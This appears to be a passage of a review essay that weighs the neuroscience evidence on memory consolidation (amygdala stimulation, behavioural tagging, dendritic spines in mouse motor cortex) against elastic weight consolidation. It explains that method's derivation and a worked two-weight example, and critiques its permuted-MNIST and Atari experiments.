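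Noradrenaline may still matter for storage in people despite these results. A swallowed pill takes 60 to 90 minutes to reach its peak, by which time the important period may be over, whereas Barsegyan and colleagues delivered their drugs straight to the amygdala as soon as training ended. But the human studies show at most that blocking noradrenaline around the time of an upsetting event can weaken the memory of it, so they do not independently confirm the rat results.

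### Stimulating the human amygdala

Electrodes can stimulate the amygdala without the delay of a pill. Surgeons sometimes implant them deep in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find where seizures begin, and some of these patients volunteer for memory experiments. In *Direct electrical stimulation of the amygdala enhances declarative memory in humans*, Inman, Manns and colleagues (2018) showed 14 such patients 160 pictures of ordinary objects. As each picture in a randomly chosen half disappeared, the researchers stimulated the amygdala for one second with a weak current of 0.5 milliamps. The patients then had to tell old pictures from new ones, both immediately and the next day, with a different set of pictures each time.

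The measure of memory was d′, which is zero for guessing and rises as people get better at separating old items from new. Unlike a count of recognised pictures, it does not rise when someone just says "old" more often. On the next day d′ was 1.60 for pictures followed by stimulation and 1.37 for the others (p = 0.003). For someone with no bias towards either answer, these scores correspond to about 79% and 75% correct. In the immediate test the difference was smaller and not significant (2.68 against 2.55).

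The benefit appeared only after a day, as you would expect if stimulation acts on storage. But the patients did so well on the immediate test that a similar benefit may have been hidden there. They reported no emotion and could not tell when they were being stimulated, so the amygdala can apparently strengthen a memory without any feeling of fear or excitement. Patients with weaker memories at the outset tended to gain more.

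The benefit was also precise in time, as patients remembered pictures shown only seconds after a stimulated one no better than other unstimulated pictures. This fits poorly with the idea that one strong event releases a supply of proteins that helps all recent memories. It does not rule that idea out, though, because every patient received stimulation throughout the session, so the study could not have detected a boost to all the pictures.

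Wahlstrom, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Direct electrical stimulation of the human amygdala enhances recognition memory for objects*, repeated the experiment in eight patients over 14 sessions, using pictures of scenes as well as objects. Several of the researchers had worked on the earlier study. Stimulation raised next-day d′ for objects by 0.23, the same gain as before, and changed it by −0.04 for scenes. Electrical pulses to the amygdala also produced larger responses at the front of the hippocampus than at the back. The front contributes more to memory for objects, and the back contributes more to memory for places.

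These findings suggest that the amygdala strengthens some kinds of memory more than others, depending on its connections. The benefit for objects now looks fairly solid, but the lack of benefit for scenes is less certain. Although a comparison of the two gains was significant, the standard test for a difference between the two effects was not (p = 0.21). If the selectivity is real, two equally important memories could be protected to different degrees because different regions store them.

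### Novelty and the rescue of weak memories

Synaptic tagging and capture, seen in brain slices, has a counterpart in behaviour. A striking experience can preserve the memory of a weak one that would otherwise fade. Moncada and Viola reported this effect in 2007 and named it behavioural tagging.

Moncada, Ballarini and Viola (2015), in *Behavioral Tagging*, review the experiment and its successors. A rat stands on a platform in a box and receives a shock when it steps down. If it hesitates longer the next time, it remembers the shock. A shock of 0.5 milliamps for three seconds leaves a lasting memory, while 0.2 milliamps for two seconds leaves one that is gone by the next day. But rats that explored an unfamiliar arena for five minutes, about an hour before or after the weak shock, still remembered the shock a day later.

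A familiar arena had no such effect. The new arena also did not help when the researchers blocked protein synthesis in the hippocampus immediately after the exploration. Exploration worked even when it came after the shock, so it cannot have helped merely by making the rats more attentive during training.

Exploration did not help when it came very close to the training, and Moncada and colleagues suggest that novelty may then disrupt the tag. In An, Yang and Wang's study, mice that experienced novelty soon after training also lost their memory of the objects' locations. Novelty can therefore either rescue or destroy a memory. It is hard to predict which will happen, because the studies differed in the training, the length of the exploration and the animals.

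Novelty can also support learning that works against an older memory. In extinction, an animal learns that a place where it once received shocks is now safe. Moncada and colleagues describe experiments in which this new learning lasted if the animal explored a new arena between two hours before the extinction session and one hour after it. Novelty therefore strengthens whatever the animal has recently learned, even when that learning suppresses an older fear. A penalty on changing important weights, by contrast, would tend to preserve the old fear.

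The evidence in people is less consistent. Ballarini, Viola and colleagues reported in 2013 that primary-school children remembered a story better the next day if they had an unfamiliar science or music lesson within an hour of hearing it, but not if the lesson came four hours before or after. Dunsmoor, Murty and colleagues (2015), in *Emotional learning selectively and retroactively strengthens memories for related events*, looked for a more selective effect. Volunteers saw pictures of animals and tools. Later, new pictures from just one of these categories came with electric shocks. In a surprise test hours afterwards, people remembered the earlier pictures from that category better, even though none of those had come with a shock. They showed no such benefit in an immediate test, or for pictures they had learned well to begin with.

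Strengthening memories retroactively would be useful, because the importance of an event often becomes clear only afterwards. But Kalbe and Schwabe (2022), in *On the search for a selective and retroactive strengthening of memory*, could not reliably reproduce the effect in a series of experiments. Patil and colleagues (2017) used money instead of shocks and found that people remembered earlier pictures better if the same category later brought a high reward. Rewarding a category may produce the effect more easily than punishing it, or the effect may be so small that only some studies find it.

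*Salient experiences enhance mundane memories through graded prioritization* (Lin and Reinhart, 2025) brings together ten studies with about 650 participants. People viewed images linked to different levels of reward and took a surprise memory test the next day. A striking event could improve memory for ordinary images seen both before and after it. The benefit for earlier images depended on how closely they resembled the event, while the benefit for later images depended on how strong the event was.

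Earlier results may have varied because an ordinary image benefits only if it is similar enough to the event. The role of resemblance also complicates the comparison with slices, because proteins that spread through a neuron should help any tagged synapse there, whatever the memory is about. Related images may activate overlapping groups of neurons, which would reconcile the two sets of results, but a recognition test cannot show whether this happens. People might also remember earlier images better because they think back to them when a similar one turns out to matter.

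A striking event sometimes weakens memory for what happens around it. *Noradrenergic mechanisms of arousal's bidirectional effects on episodic memory* describes an experiment in which emotional pictures interrupted a series of neutral objects. People on a placebo were worse at remembering a low-priority object that came immediately after an emotional picture, and propranolol prevented this loss. Noradrenaline can evidently increase the contrast between what people are trying to remember and everything else by weakening memory for everything else.

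### Vivid, lasting and accurate memories

A vivid memory feels rich and immediate, a persistent one is still there years later, and an accurate one matches what happened. A memory can have one of these qualities without the others. The gain in Barsegyan's rats and Inman's patients was in accuracy, because their tests required them to tell familiar or unfamiliar things apart. But they were tested only a day later, and no one tried to mislead them or teach them anything that conflicted with the original memory.

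Outside the laboratory, emotional memories are often more vivid than accurate. Emotion reliably increases the feeling of remembering, but Schwabe (2013) points out that it does not necessarily make memories more accurate and sometimes makes people more likely to "recognise" things they never saw. Tully and Bolshakov describe work in which emotion raised people's confidence in their memories without making the memories more correct.

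The longest test of this kind began within a week of the September 11, 2001, attacks, when researchers across the United States surveyed people about how they had learned of the attacks and what they knew about them. *A Ten-Year Follow-Up of a Study of Memory for the Attack of September 11, 2001* (Hirst, Phelps and colleagues, 2015) compared these answers with later ones, the last given almost ten years after the attacks. People forgot or changed many details in the first year, but their accounts changed little after that. Their confidence stayed high throughout.

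After ten years, the intensity of people's reaction to the news did not predict how consistently they described hearing it, as it should have if emotion protected memories from alteration. This is not decisive, since almost everyone was shaken and the study had no comparable unemotional event. Talarico and Rubin (2003), in *Confidence, not consistency, characterizes flashbulb memories*, made that comparison over a shorter period. They asked students on September 12 about the news of the attacks and about a recent everyday event, and tested them again up to 32 weeks later. Both memories became less consistent at a similar rate, but the students continued to find the memory of September 11 more vivid and to believe in it more strongly.

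An emotional memory may still be hard to weaken deliberately. Some researchers think that recalling a memory makes it briefly fragile again, so it must be re-stored, a process called reconsolidation. Lonergan and colleagues found that propranolol before recall reduced later emotional memory by 0.56 standard deviations across eight laboratory experiments, though the results varied widely. In *Updated and rectified meta-analysis shows no effect of propranolol versus placebo*, Steenen, van Westrhenen and colleagues (2022) found no such benefit for traumatic memories. A traumatic memory could thus be unaffected by the drug and still change in its details with each retelling.

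In the September 11 surveys, people who changed their account of how they heard the news were more likely to repeat the new version than to return to the original. They were more likely to correct mistakes about the attacks themselves, because they could learn those facts from newspapers, television and other people, while hardly anyone else could tell them where they had been standing when they heard.

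## Enlarged synapses in mouse motor cortex and the skills they support

Researchers can use a microscope to track synapses in a living mouse and relate changes in them to the animal's memory. Experiments on brain slices can't make this link because there is no memory to test, and most experiments on emotional arousal don't examine synapses. Most excitatory synapses in the cortex sit on dendritic spines, which are small protrusions from the branches (dendrites) where a neuron receives its inputs. Larger spines usually carry stronger synapses, so when a spine grows, it is a visible sign that its synapse has strengthened.

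*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) uses a few studies of this kind as the biological argument for elastic weight consolidation, a training method that restrains changes to important weights. When a mouse learns a skill, some of its dendritic spines enlarge. These spines persist while the mouse learns other tasks, and the mouse loses the skill if they are erased. Kirkpatrick and colleagues infer that the cortex stores a skill in synapses that are "rendered less plastic".

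The cited experiments are good evidence that particular synapses support particular skills, but much weaker evidence that those synapses resist change.

### New spines after rotarod training

Yang, Pan and Gan (2009), in *Stably maintained dendritic spines are associated with lifelong memories*, trained mice on a rotarod, a rod that spins faster until the mouse falls off. The rod sped up from 0 to 100 revolutions per minute over three minutes, and each mouse had 20 trials a day, scored by the average speed it reached. Some neurons in layer V of the cortex made a fluorescent protein, which let the researchers photograph the same stretches of dendrite before and after training through skull thinned to about 20 microns.

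Two days of training increased spine formation in the forelimb area of motor cortex by about 5–7%. Mice that ran similar distances on a slow, steady rod showed no increase, and neither did the whisker area of the trained mice. The new spines therefore seem to result from learning rather than exercise.

More than three quarters of the new spines disappeared within two weeks, though more of them lasted when training continued for at least four days. The mice that kept the most new spines from the first two days performed best on day 7 (r = 0.93), while the total number of new spines gained over the week was almost uncorrelated with performance (r = −0.13). The lasting new spines may hold the skill, but the loss of older spines correlated with performance just as closely (r = 0.94), and both could be by-products of how well a mouse had learned.

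Only two of the 42 spines that formed in motor cortex during the two days of training were still there three months later. The sample is so small that the true proportion could be anywhere from under 1% to about 16%. Yang and colleagues therefore fitted a curve to the accumulation of new spines in the whisker area. They estimated that about 0.8% of new spines have an average lifetime of more than six years, twice as long as a mouse lives. On this estimate, the spines that form during two days of learning and last for the rest of the animal's life make up 0.04% of all its spines, which could still be about two million. This is a long extrapolation, and for motor cortex it relies on data from a different region.

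Mice that trained on a skill for a week at one month old still outperformed untrained mice at four months, although they had lost about 30% of the spines they had when training began. A skill can therefore survive considerable turnover in the circuit, and we can infer little about the fate of any one spine from the skill's survival. Motor cortex may not be where the skill is mainly stored by then, since Scheib et al. (2026) cite evidence that it matters most in the early stages of learning a new skill.

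Kirkpatrick and colleagues cite this paper by Yang and colleagues for both the enlargement of spines and their persistence through later learning. However, Yang's group counted spines and did not measure their volume. They also taught some mice a second skill, running backwards on the rod, and counted another burst of new spines, but they did not report what happened to the spines from the first skill.

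A later paper from the same laboratory, *Sleep promotes branch-specific formation of dendritic spines after learning* (2014), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues also cite, provides better support for persistence. It reports that new spines from one running task survived when the mice learned another. It also reports that the two tasks produced new spines on different branches. The second task may therefore never have put the first task's spines at risk.

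### Erasing recently enlarged spines with light

Testing whether a skill depends on particular spines requires changing those spines without changing the others. Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues did this in *Labelling and optical erasure of synaptic memory traces in the motor cortex* (2015). They built AS-PaRac1, an artificial protein that collects in recently enlarged or newly formed spines and shrinks them under blue light.

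The labelling resembles synaptic tagging and capture. Activity prompts the neuron to make the protein, and potentiated spines capture more of it than small, stable ones do. The light-sensitive part is a modified form of Rac1, an enzyme that regulates the actin filaments inside a spine. In cultured slices, light shrank the labelled spines but not their unlabelled neighbours.

In living mice, rotarod training remodelled about 15% of the spines on 16% of the neurons in layers II and III, and about 5% of the spines on 23% of the neurons in layer V (Hoshiba, Wada and Hayashi-Takagi, 2017, *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning*). If the remaining neurons changed little, training remodelled roughly 2% of all spines in the upper layers and 1% in layer V.

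Shining blue light on the motor cortex then disrupted the skill. Mice that carried only a red fluorescent protein kept the skill, so the light alone did not cause the loss. The disruption was largest in the mice that had improved most during training.

In the most important control, the researchers labelled and shrank the spines that had potentiated during a different motor task in the same part of the cortex, and rotarod performance did not suffer. So shrinking an arbitrary set of recently active spines was not enough to disrupt the skill. *Neuronal Activity at Synapse Resolution*, a review of tools for studying synapses, treats this as evidence that potentiated synapses help to represent a specific motor memory. This result is the strongest causal evidence in any of these studies.

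*The Role of Rac GTPase in Dendritic Spine Morphogenesis and Memory* reports that light disrupted the skill when delivered immediately or one day after training, but not two days after, so the result applies only to recent memories. The label may have faded by then, or the skill may have come to rely on other synapses. In either case, the experiment cannot show that the spines from the first two days still support the skill months later.

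"Erasure" may also be too strong a word. In *Interplay between α2-chimaerin and Rac1 activity determines dynamic maintenance of long-term memory*, researchers used light to activate Rac1 in hippocampal neurons that had been active during training. Memory dropped immediately on day 4 but had fully or partly recovered by day 7. A poor rotarod score soon after the light could therefore mean a temporary disturbance, although the experiment does not prove that the rotarod skill would have come back, because it targeted whole neurons in another region.

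Activating Rac1 does not always shrink a spine. In *Transient Photoactivation of Rac1 Induces Persistent Structural LTP Independent of CaMKII*, Saneyoshi, Suematsu and Hayashi (2025) report that brief activation produced lasting structural potentiation in hippocampal spines, roughly the opposite effect. Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues checked that their version of Rac1 caused shrinkage, but a different version may not have the same effect, nor may theirs in a different kind of neuron.

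When mice practised the rotarod again after the light exposure, many of the same spines potentiated a second time. The light had removed the added strength, but apparently not whatever causes practice of this skill to strengthen those particular spines. The cause could simply be the wiring of their inputs.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues treat the erasure as causal evidence that mechanisms protecting the strengthened synapses are critical for keeping a skill. But the experiment targeted the synapses themselves and did not test any protective mechanism. Similarly, if an engineer set a few hundred of a network's weights to zero and accuracy on an old task collapsed, this would show that the weights were important, but not whether anything had been protecting them from change.

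### Two running tasks on different branches

Cichon and Gan (2015), in *Branch-specific dendritic Ca²⁺ spikes cause persistent synaptic plasticity*, studied mice learning two tasks. The mice ran forwards or backwards on a treadmill while the researchers imaged calcium in the uppermost branches of layer V neurons in motor cortex. Sometimes a whole branch produces a calcium spike, a large surge of calcium that can change the strength of the branch's synapses.

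Forward and backward running triggered calcium spikes on different dendritic branches, even within a single neuron. Spines that were active during a calcium spike became stronger and stayed that way. The two tasks could therefore strengthen separate sets of synapses.

Cichon and Gan then inactivated the interneurons that make somatostatin, inhibitory cells that act on these branches. With those cells inactive, the two tasks often triggered calcium spikes on the same branch. Spines that had potentiated during the first task weakened if they were active in the seconds before a calcium spike from the second. When the mice learned the second task, they also lost their improvement on the first.

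Cichon and Gan's result is close to catastrophic forgetting in a mouse. Kirkpatrick and colleagues cite it, together with the work of Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues, as a case in which selectively erasing spines made an animal forget. However, Cichon and Gan removed the separation between two tasks rather than selecting spines to erase, and learning the second task then caused the forgetting.

This result fits poorly with the idea that learning locks important synapses against change. These spines had strengthened during the first task, and the skill apparently depended on them, yet they weakened as soon as the second task activated their branch. If the first task had made them less plastic, the effect was too small to preserve the skill.

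Inactivating the interneurons might have both removed the separation between tasks and made recently potentiated spines easier to change. Inhibition limits how much calcium enters a branch, and calcium helps determine whether a synapse changes, so the same cells could normally keep the tasks apart and restrain changes at those spines. The experiment cannot distinguish these effects. It is also unclear how independently a neuron's branches normally behave, since other recordings have found that they share much of their activity with the rest of the cell.

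### Locked synapses or separate storage

There are two ways a mouse could keep one skill while learning a second. The first skill's synapses might be locked, so that they change less than other synapses would when the second task drives them. Or the second task might mostly drive other synapses, so that the first skill's synapses remain just as changeable but are left mostly undisturbed. In the earlier example with two weights, locking would hold w₁ near 1 while the network trained on task B. With separate storage, task B would use a third weight, and w₁ would need no protection.

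Other findings from Hayashi-Takagi's laboratory fit fairly well with the idea that different skills are stored in separate synapses. Mice spent two days learning the rotarod and two days learning to cross a beam, another hind-limb task. More than half of the spines that potentiated during beam training had not potentiated during rotarod training. The two tasks overlapped more in neurons than in spines, so a neuron could take part in both skills through largely different synapses.

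But the separation was incomplete. A sizeable minority of the spines labelled after beam training had also been labelled after rotarod training. Some may have kept the label from rotarod training, and others may have potentiated twice. A mechanism that locks important synapses would have to protect the spines that serve both tasks, and these experiments do not show how those spines changed.

Locking the synapses that support one skill can cause a later skill to be stored on others, just as an importance penalty steers training on a new task towards the less important weights. Finding two skills on different branches therefore does not rule out a lock on the first.

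Training mice on the tasks in reverse order would help distinguish the explanations. If a lock pushes the second task onto other branches, the branches active during backward running should depend on whether the mouse learned forward running first. If each task has its own branches and these stay the same in either order, a lock isn't needed to explain the separation. Cichon and Gan's interneuron result makes the second possibility more likely, because inhibition was enough to keep the tasks on separate branches.

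On present evidence, the first skill probably survives mainly because the second is mostly stored elsewhere. If so, the closest engineering counterpart is a method that uses a different part of a network for each task, rather than one that penalizes changes to important weights.

### How to test for reduced plasticity

Some older experiments on the hippocampus seem to show reduced plasticity after learning. Hoshiba and colleagues describe work in which learning potentiated hippocampal synapses and left less room for electrical stimulation to potentiate them further. But a synapse near its maximum strength may still be easy to weaken, even if it cannot strengthen further. In another experiment, inducing LTP just before training disrupted new spatial learning but left well-established spatial memories intact. This result has the same ambiguity as the motor cortex findings, because the old memories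 may have resisted the change or may no longer have depended on the stimulated synapses.

A newer imaging study, *Functional synaptic connectivity shapes spine stability in the hippocampus*, links a spine's stability to its functional connections and notes that the factors behind spine longevity are only partly understood. Identifying those factors could reveal what marks a synapse for preservation. Longevity is still an indirect measure of plasticity, because a spine can remain in place while its synapse weakens.

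A direct test of whether potentiated spines become less plastic would apply the same stimulus, some days after training, to spines that had potentiated during the task and spines that had not. Researchers can already enlarge a single spine without affecting its neighbours by using a laser to release glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter, at that spine. The two groups would need to match in size, since a large spine can grow less and shrink more than a small one. The test would also have to include stimulation that weakens synapses, because new learning can overwrite a strong synapse by weakening it. The potentiated spines would be less plastic if they changed less than the others in both directions.

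To link this to memory, researchers would have to block whatever made the trained spines less plastic and then teach the mouse a second task that uses the same spines. If the first skill survived the block but was lost after the mouse learned the second task, the mechanism would be protecting the skill from being overwritten. If the skill faded even without the second task, the mechanism would be preventing decay.

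## Elastic weight consolidation on permuted digits and Atari games

The mouse experiments don't establish whether important synapses become harder to change, but a programmer can impose that rule on a network's weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, compare elastic weight consolidation (EWC) to tying each weight to its old value with a spring, with stiffer springs for the weights that affect the old task more.

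Elastic weight consolidation is useful only if the network can solve the new task without moving far from its solution to the old one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues expect this to be possible in large networks because many different settings of the weights give the same performance, so one that solves the new task probably lies near the old solution.

### From the posterior after task A to a penalty during task B

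The derivation treats training as a problem in Bayesian statistics, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights instead of picking a single best one. Here θ is the full list of weights, and D_A and D_B are the training data for tasks A and B. The prior, p(θ), is the distribution over θ before any data are seen. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data from task A to give the posterior, p(θ | D_A), in which settings that predict the data well have a higher probability than they did under the prior.

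The posterior after task A then becomes the prior for task B:

log p(θ | D_A, D_B) = log p(D_B | θ) + log p(θ | D_A) − log p(D_B | D_A)

The last term does not depend on the weights, so it does not affect training. The first term on the right measures how well the weights predict the data for task B, and its negative is the usual training loss, L_B(θ). The middle term contains everything about task A that matters for learning task B. A learner that kept this term exactly could discard D_A and still reach the same posterior as one that saw both tasks together.

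Nobody can store that distribution exactly for a network with millions of weights. EWC uses a much simpler substitute, and Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, sets out the steps:

1. Train on task A until the weights settle at θ∗_A, a setting where −log p(θ | D_A) is at a minimum. The slope there is zero, so what matters nearby is the curvature, or how steeply the function rises in each direction.
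2. Treat the function as an exact quadratic bowl around θ∗_A. This amounts to replacing the posterior with a Gaussian, or bell curve, which is narrow in the directions where the bowl is steep. Statisticians call this the Laplace approximation.
3. Estimate the curvature as the number of training examples in task A times the Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive the network's predicted probabilities are to small changes in its weights. EWC ignores the small contribution of the original prior.
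4. Keep only the diagonal of the Fisher information, which has one number for each weight, and discard the entries that describe how pairs of weights interact. For a million weights, the full matrix would have a trillion entries.

The Laplace approximation tends to make the Gaussian too narrow when data are limited. Kirkpatrick and colleagues therefore replaced the number of examples with an adjustable multiplier, λ. Training on task B then minimises

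L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ∗_A,i)²

where

- L(θ) is the total loss and L_B(θ) is the loss on task B alone;
- i labels the weights, and Σ adds up the terms for all of them;
- θ_i is the current value of weight i, and θ∗_A,i is its value at the end of task A;
- F_i is the importance of weight i, taken from the diagonal of the Fisher information for task A;
- λ is the penalty strength, which sets how much task A counts against task B.

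The slope of the penalty for one weight is λF_i(θ_i − θ∗_A,i), so the pull back towards the old value grows with the weight's importance, F_i, and, as with a spring, with the distance the weight has moved.

### What the Fisher information measures

Suppose a trained network looks at an image x from task A and gives each possible answer y a probability, p(y | x). For one weight and one answer, take the derivative of log p(y | x) with respect to that weight. It shows how fast the probability of the answer would change if the weight moved slightly. Some answers become more likely and others less, and the average of these derivatives, with each answer counted according to its probability, is always zero. Squaring them first stops them from cancelling. The Fisher information for the weight is the average of the squares over the answers and then over the images:

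F_i = average over x of Σ_y p(y | x) (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θ_i)²

A corner pixel in an image of a handwritten digit is almost always blank. If its value is zero in every image, the weights from it have no effect on any prediction and their Fisher information is zero, so training on task B can change them freely. A weight from a pixel near the centre will usually have higher Fisher information.

Near a minimum, the Fisher information approximates the second derivative of the loss, but a program can calculate it from first derivatives alone, which ordinary training already uses. It also can't be negative, so moving a weight away from its old value never lowers the penalty. Researchers had used quadratic penalties in place of old data before, but only in small models, because their methods recalculated the curvature for every example or inverted very large matrices. The computation EWC needs grows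 only in proportion to the number of weights and the number of examples.

The program needs data from task A to calculate F_i, but it can discard them afterwards. It then keeps two extra numbers for each weight, the old value and the importance. (Researchers calculate the average in several ways, and the choice affects how well the method works.)

In EWC, a weight's importance is how much small changes to it affect the network's output on the old task, not whether that task was worth learning. Emotional arousal, by contrast, can track whether an event mattered to the animal. EWC can account for a task's value only through λ, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues chose by trying different values. Choosing λ well requires checking performance on both the old and new tasks.

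### A two-weight example

Suppose task A has loss ½[100(θ₁ − 1)² + (θ₂ − 1)²] and task B has loss 5(θ₁ + θ₂)². Training on task A sets both weights to 1, where the loss is 0 on A and 20 on B. The curvature of A's loss is 100 for θ₁ and 1 for θ₂, and these values serve as F₁ and F₂.

| Training on task B | θ₁ | θ₂ | Cost on A | Cost on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 0 | 0 | 50.5 | 0 |
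| Uniform penalty of 50.5 per weight | 0.72 | 0.72 | 4.06 | 10.26 |
| Fisher-weighted penalty, λ = 1 | 0.98 | −0.80 | 1.64 | 0.16 |

Task B requires the two weights to sum to zero, regardless of which one moves. Plain gradient descent moves both equally, which ruins performance on task A, almost entirely because of the change in θ₁.

The uniform penalty adds ½ × 50.5 × (θ_i − 1)² for each weight. Both weights still move equally, but they stop much sooner. The coefficient 50.5 is the average of the two curvatures and gives the lowest combined loss of any uniform penalty in this example, about 14.3. A stronger penalty would reduce the loss on A but raise it further on B, and a weaker one would do the reverse.

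The Fisher-weighted penalty barely changes θ₁ but moves θ₂ a long way, giving a combined loss of about 1.8. Raising λ to 10 lowers the loss on A to 0.50 but raises the loss on B to 4.95, so the method still has to trade one task against the other, although the tradeoff is far better.

This example suits EWC perfectly because task A's loss is quadratic and its weights do not interact. With λ = 1, the penalty is identical to A's loss, so training on B with the penalty is the same as training on both tasks at once. The earlier example, in which task A had the loss (w₁ + w₂ − 2)² and task B had the loss (w₁ − 3)², suits it less well. After task A, both weights are 1 and both have a curvature of 2. With λ = 1, EWC stops at w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1, with a loss of 1 on each task. The full matrix of curvatures also shows that lowering w₂ can make up for raising w₁. A penalty that used the full matrix would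 lead training to w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1, which solves both tasks exactly, but EWC uses only the diagonal and misses this solution.

### Permuted digits

The first experiments with real networks used permuted MNIST, another set of tasks made from the MNIST digits. For each task, Kirkpatrick and colleagues chose one random shuffle of the pixels and applied it to every image. The shuffled digits look like noise to a person, but every version is equally hard for a simple fully connected network, which has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. Each version still needs a different solution.

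They trained a network with two hidden layers of 400 units on three such tasks in turn, without returning to earlier data. Under plain gradient descent, accuracy on the first task began falling as soon as training on the second started, and continued to fall. A uniform penalty preserved much more of the first task but prevented the network from learning the second properly. With EWC, the network learned the new tasks well and retained the old ones. These three outcomes match those in the two-weight example, though this network has hundreds of thousands of weights.

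A second experiment used a longer sequence of tasks and compared EWC with dropout, a standard technique that switches off random units during training. Earlier work with dropout had achieved reasonable results on at most two permutations. To get the best results from dropout, the researchers tried 50 combinations of settings. They also stopped training on each task when the average error across all the tasks so far began to rise, and went back to the best weights. Even so, performance with dropout got much worse as tasks were added, while the error with EWC grew only modestly.

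Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested whether EWC gives each task its own weights, as the mouse cortex seems to do for different skills. They compared the Fisher information for pairs of tasks in a network with six hidden layers. Their overlap score is 0 when two tasks depend on entirely different weights and 1 when the pattern of importance is the same. When the tasks differed only in an 8 × 8 square of pixels in the middle of the image, overlap was high in every layer. When they differed in a 26 × 26 square, nearly the whole image, overlap was low in the early layers but higher near the output. The layers near the output could serve both tasks because the answers were still the digits 0 to 9.

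Permuted MNIST is a fairly easy test for elastic weight consolidation. Shuffling the pixels moves the blank ones, so some weights that one task never used become useful for the next, and the importance-based penalty leaves those weights free to change. The network also doesn't need to identify which task an image belongs to, because every task has the same ten answers. Success on this test shows that the penalty can steer learning into spare weights when there are plenty of them.

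The diagonal approximation also limits performance even on this benchmark. *Online Structured Laplace Approximations for Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* describes a related method that estimates some of the interactions between weights. The method achieved over 90% accuracy across a sequence of 50 permuted tasks, substantially better than earlier methods.

### Random patterns and a full network

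The 2017 *PNAS* version of the paper adds a simpler test whose result can be predicted mathematically. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network with 1,000 weights and no hidden layers to link random patterns to random yes-or-no answers, then tracked how clearly the first pattern stood out from the interference caused by later ones.

At first, plain gradient descent and EWC did about equally well, and the signal from the first pattern declined slowly. As the number of patterns approached 1,000, the signal began to fall exponentially under plain gradient descent but continued its slow decline under EWC. EWC therefore retained more patterns when the network was about full. In this test, importance grows in proportion to the number of patterns seen, so the network learns more slowly as it goes on, and the benefit seems to depend little on picking out particular weights.

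Past that capacity, EWC did worse than plain gradient descent, which still keeps the most recent patterns. In the original method, importance can only accumulate, so the weights become steadily harder to change. Eventually the network can neither recall old patterns nor store new ones, much like an overloaded Hopfield network.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues did not see this failure in their digit and Atari experiments, probably because those networks were well below capacity. It is still a serious limitation for a system that has to keep learning indefinitely.

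### Ten Atari games

The Atari experiments were much harder. The learner was a deep Q-network (DQN), which takes the screen image as input and estimates how much future score each joystick action will bring. For each experiment, the researchers picked ten games at random from 19 that a separate DQN could learn to play at human level within 50 million frames. A single network then played the games one at a time, in long stretches and random order, returning to each several times. The researchers tested it on all ten games at regular intervals, with training turned off during the tests.

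A score of 0 on a game meant random play and 1 meant human level, with no credit for anything higher, so the maximum total was 10. Under plain gradient descent, the network never learned to play more than one game at a time, and its total stayed below 1. With EWC, it learned to play several. These results are averages over ten sets of games, with four runs of each.

The penalty did not work alone, however. The agent also had:

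- **Replay buffers.** It kept a separate store of recent experience for each game it recognised, and learned from a shuffled mixture of this experience. The paper gives the size of the store as 500,000 experiences in one place and 50,000 in another. Replay handled learning over short periods, and EWC was meant to preserve skills over longer ones.
- **Task recognition.** A separate program modelled what the screen looked like in each game, so that it could infer which game was being played and notice a new one. EWC needs this information to know when to calculate importance and which penalties to apply.
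- **Game-specific parameters.** Each unit had its own offset and multiplier for each game, so the agent could adjust its responses to one game without affecting the others. All the games shared the remaining weights.
- **A larger network.** It had about four times as many parameters as the standard DQN.

The EWC penalty for a game took effect only after the agent had played that game for 20 million frames. EWC's advantage over plain gradient descent appeared once the agent began returning to protected games.

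Kirkpatrick and colleagues report a separate test for only one of these aids, task recognition. Telling the agent which game it was playing, rather than having it infer this, improved the total score only modestly. The game-specific parameters keep part of each skill separate, as different dendritic branches do in mouse motor cortex, but it is hard to judge how much they contributed.

Even with all this help, the agent did not match the total score of ten separate DQNs, each trained on one game. Some shortfall would be unsurprising in any network sharing its weights among ten games, but Kirkpatrick and colleagues suspected that the importance estimates also contributed, and they devised a test.

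### Weights that only seem unimportant

They trained an agent on one game, such as *Breakout*, and added random noise to its weights while it played. If the Fisher information measures importance correctly, noise should do less damage when it falls mainly on the weights with low values. They compared three kinds of noise:

1. Uniform noise disturbed all weights equally.
2. Inverse-Fisher noise disturbed each weight more the lower its importance, which imitates the changes that EWC allows.
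3. Null-space noise disturbed only the weights that, according to the Fisher information, had no effect at all on the network's output.

The agent was more robust to inverse-Fisher noise than to uniform noise of the same size, whichever game it had learned. So the diagonal of the Fisher information does help identify which weights matter.

Null-space noise damaged the score about as much as inverse-Fisher noise did, though it should have been harmless at any size. The method was overconfident that certain weights were unimportant. In terms of the derivation, the Gaussian was too wide in those directions, so it treated some weight values as harmless when they made the agent play badly.

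One likely reason is that the Fisher information describes only very small changes around the trained weights. Many networks use units that output zero until their input passes a threshold. If a unit outputs zero for every example in the sample, small changes to its incoming weights have no effect, so the Fisher information for those weights is zero. But a large enough change can push the unit past its threshold and disturb everything downstream. The diagonal also cannot capture cases where changing several weights together does harm, even though changing any one of them alone would not.

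The agent may have estimated importance from too small a sample. It used 100 batches of stored experience, or about 3,200 experiences if these batches were the same size as those used in training. A weight that matters only in a rare situation could easily look unimportant in such a sample.

This error is worse than it may seem, because the penalty pushes change onto the weights it leaves unprotected. If EWC wrongly gives a weight zero importance, the penalty does not limit how far training on the next task can move it. Increasing λ does not help, because the penalty on that weight remains zero.

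### More than two tasks

For a third task, Kirkpatrick and colleagues propose keeping the weights close to the values they had after each of the two earlier tasks. In their Atari agent, each protected game added its own penalty, which pulled the weights toward their values at the end of a stretch of play on that game. Huszár objects that adding separate penalties counts the earliest tasks more than once.

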